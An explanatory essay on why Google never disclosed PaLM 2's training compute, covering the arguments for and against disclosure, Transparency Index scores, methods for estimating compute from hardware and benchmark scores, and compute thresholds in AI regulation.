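Google's publication rules later became stricter. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the group had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy for papers. In the story, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said the group was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that would put Google's Gemini models in a bad light. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes a six-month embargo on papers that Google considers strategic. It also reports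 that one current researcher could not imagine Google releasing the Transformer paper today. That 2017 paper by Google researchers introduced the design behind both PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

A six-month embargo doesn't explain why PaLM 2's compute is still secret. Counted from the launch, it would have ended in November 2023, before Gemini began to replace the model.

Google has also been late with model cards. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, and on 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the card was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published it. Publishing the card on time might not have revealed the model's compute, though, since PaLM 2's card came out on launch day and listed compute as "Not reported".

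### The case for withholding compute

A developer that publishes its training compute helps rivals estimate the cost of building a similar model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that companies investing heavily in computing may regard it as a core competitive advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it. This was a serious reason for secrecy when PaLM 2 was new and Google was competing with OpenAI for chatbot users, but it is much weaker now because rivals would learn little of use from the training compute of a 2023 model.

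Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's competitive and safety reasons for sharing less were "self evident". In a passage of the interview that the blogger Tim Boucher reproduced, Sutskever said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. He expected AI to become so powerful that open-sourcing it would make no sense.

That is a reasonable argument against releasing a dangerous model or a detailed recipe for one. It is a much weaker argument against publishing a rounded compute total, because nobody could build a model from it without the data, code and chips. The figure could still do some harm by showing other developers how much capability a given investment produces, and so encouraging them to spend as much.

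*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports more mundane reasons from some developers. Some didn't have the information, occasionally because an outside supplier held it. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing information. The researchers also note that compute figures bear on environmental impact, so disclosing them could expose a developer to legal liability.

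Google is unlikely to have left out PaLM 2's training compute for lack of information. It designed and owned the chips, and it knew the total well enough to say it was larger than PaLM's.

### The case for disclosing it

Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2023 that without transparency the public cannot hold AI developers to account and governments cannot regulate them effectively. They compared developers to social media companies, and argued that those companies' secrecy about moderation and user data had contributed to serious harm. They also argued that AI developers could disclose more without much damage to their business. None of the ten companies they assessed met more than 54 of their 100 criteria, but 82 of the criteria were each met by at least one company, which suggested that the others could meet them too.

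That last argument did not apply to total compute in 2023, which was one of the few criteria that no company met. The evidence improved in 2024, when six companies disclosed new information about their compute use. But this does not show that disclosure would have done little harm to Google, whose market position was very different from that of a small company selling to businesses.

Critics of OpenAI's decision said that secrecy makes it harder to replicate the company's work and to develop safeguards against the threats such models pose, according to a Verge article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. The head of Iris.ai, a European AI startup, warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that Google's restrictions would stifle innovation.

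In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) of Epoch AI ask developers to report their compute figures so that researchers and policymakers can see how quickly the largest models are growing. They had identified 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might have passed that level but lacked confirmed training details.

Full disclosure also lets readers catch and correct mistakes. In 2024 the AI company Writer reported training a model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, and gave the total as 910,000 chip-hours and 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days amount to 1.8 million chip-hours. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, the reported compute implies 40% utilization over 1.8 million chip-hours, or 80% over 910,000. Only 40% is realistic, so Writer's chip-hour figure is probably half what it should be.

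### Google's record in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave PaLM 2 one point out of seven for compute, has had three editions, and Google earned one compute point in each.

| Edition | Google model | Compute points | Google's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PaLM 2 | 1 of 7 | 14% | 17% |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 1 of 7 | 14% | 51% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 1 of 9 | 11% | 26% |

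PaLM 2 earned its point for naming the hardware's owner, and Gemini 2.5's point was almost as easy to earn. In 2025, nine of the thirteen companies earned a point for naming their compute provider and the other four earned no compute points, so Google's one point must have been for naming its provider.

The averages are harder to compare. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of searching public documents themselves, and some companies published new figures in those reports. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the criteria and scored a different group of companies, so the fall from 51% to 26% is partly due to these changes.

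Smaller developers accounted for much of the improvement in compute scores between 2023 and 2024. The scores of AI21 Labs and of a group led by BigCode and Hugging Face each rose by 86 percentage points, while those of Google, OpenAI and Amazon did not change. The improvement did not always last. AI21 Labs disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

By 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their final training runs. Wan and colleagues point out that developers were most secretive about the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, had taken the most compute. They conclude that transparency is largely a company's own choice, since IBM earned every compute point and several companies earned none. IBM shows that full disclosure is possible, but it was not competing to build the largest models.

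IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which the final pre-training run accounted for only $2 million. Data processing cost $4 million, and the rest went on experiments and later tuning. The 2025 index has separate criteria for the compute used in the final run and the total including experiments. The estimate of 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM 2 covers only the final run, so Google's total spending on the project could have been considerably higher than the cost of that run.

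### GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra

For GPT-4, estimators relied on second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware and the length of the run, because they had no official comparison with an earlier model and no leaked document like the one CNBC saw. *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100 chips and an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. That interval spans a factor of about 5, close to the factor of 6 for PaLM 2, although the PaLM 2 range assumes the leaked parameter count is correct.

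The training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts it at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times its figure for PaLM 2, but gives the estimate its lowest confidence grade, "Speculative". The estimate combines Ultra's benchmark scores with guesses about the hardware, including that Google used 57,000 TPU v4 chips, equivalent to 14 full pods.

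The hardware method depends heavily on guesses. At 40% utilization, 57,000 TPU v4 chips would need about three months to perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Google has not published the length of the run, and anything from two to six months seems possible. With utilization between 30% and 50%, the total for 57,000 chips would range from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of chips is also uncertain, since press reports mentioned 77,000 as well. An estimate on an online forum, based on much the same clues, was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 60% higher than Epoch AI's. Neither estimate is clearly better, because the difference comes from quantities that only Google knows.

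A developer can narrow such a range considerably with one or two partial disclosures. xAI disclosed that it trained Grok 3 with around 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. Epoch AI combined this ratio with the training time and the size of the cluster, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to estimate 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and grades the estimate "Confident". Google published only the direction of the change in compute from PaLM to PaLM 2. With even a rounded ratio, readers could have estimated PaLM 2's compute by multiplying the ratio by PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

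Cost is a less useful clue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". To convert that into operations, an estimator has to guess the price of a chip-hour, the arithmetic precision and the utilization. Reasonable guesses give estimates from about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 without giving its parameter or token count. That April, Rahman and colleagues had no compute estimate for it. Epoch AI later added an estimate of 1.58 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred entirely from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI used the same approach for OpenAI's GPT-4o and several of Anthropic's Claude models.

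Epoch AI begins by collecting models with known training compute, such as Meta's Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4, and their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. Small models score little better than chance, scores then rise with compute, and they level off as models approach full marks. A simple version of the curve is:

s = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

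Here s is the score as a fraction of full marks, g is the score from guessing, and C is training compute. The constant m sets the position of the middle of the curve and k sets its steepness. Once the known models have fixed these constants, the estimator can solve for the compute of an unknown model:

log₁₀C = m + (1/k) × ln((s − g) / (1 − s))

Epoch AI repeats this across benchmarks and tests the procedure by leaving out some of the known results and checking that the estimates remain reasonable. It can combine the result with information about a developer's hardware, when it has any.

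The method works badly near the top of a benchmark, where a small change in score greatly changes the estimate. Suppose that guessing scores 25%, m is 24 and k is 2. Going from 80% to 82% then raises the estimated compute from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or by 18%, but going from 95% to 97% raises it from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or by 86%. A few ambiguous questions could account for a two-point difference, which is one reason to use many benchmarks, including hard ones.

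A more basic problem is that the curve shows how much compute the known models would have needed to reach a given score. A developer with better data or a better design needs less, so the method will overestimate its compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by using reference models of similar efficiency. When estimating the compute of leading models from 2024, it used only reference models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But outsiders can't easily judge the efficiency of a model whose compute is undisclosed, because efficiency is capability relative to compute.

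Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with compute or design. A model does better on a test if its training data included the questions, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A small model trained on the output of a larger one can also score well for the amount of compute used to train it.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores would work poorly for PaLM 2. The estimate would count gains from the model's better data and architecture as extra compute, so it could not show how much of the improvement over PaLM came from compute.

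The same circularity affects studies of many models. If a researcher plotted benchmark scores against compute for every model in Epoch AI's database, the models with benchmark-based estimates would fall close to the fitted curve, because Epoch AI used that curve to estimate their compute. Including them would make the relationship look stronger than the independent evidence supports. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude these models from such studies, and it records the estimation method in its database so that they can.

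### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws now use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has additional duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks.

PaLM 2 predates the Act, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to apply such a threshold. The central estimate of 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the threshold, but a 37% increase would put it above, and plausible estimates go as high as 1.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 also includes values on both sides. Its estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is only 1.6 times the threshold, far less than the factor of 31 that the estimate's "Speculative" grade allows for.

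Regulators don't have to rely on these estimates, because a developer can count its own operations. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Act provides for some disclosures to government and others to companies that build on a model, without requiring full publication. A regulator could therefore receive a figure that rivals never see, which would partly address the competitive objection. Independent researchers would still be unable to check whether a developer had classified its model correctly.

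An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 created a US reporting rule based on compute. Its main threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, well above any plausible figure for PaLM 2. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later that year, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Rahman and colleagues calculated in 2024 that if the training compute of the largest models kept growing fourfold each year, by 2026 those models would use over 1,000 times as much as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. They suggest that governments may need to raise their thresholds to stay focused on the most capable models. To choose new thresholds, governments would need reliable compute figures for those models, whose developers disclose the least.
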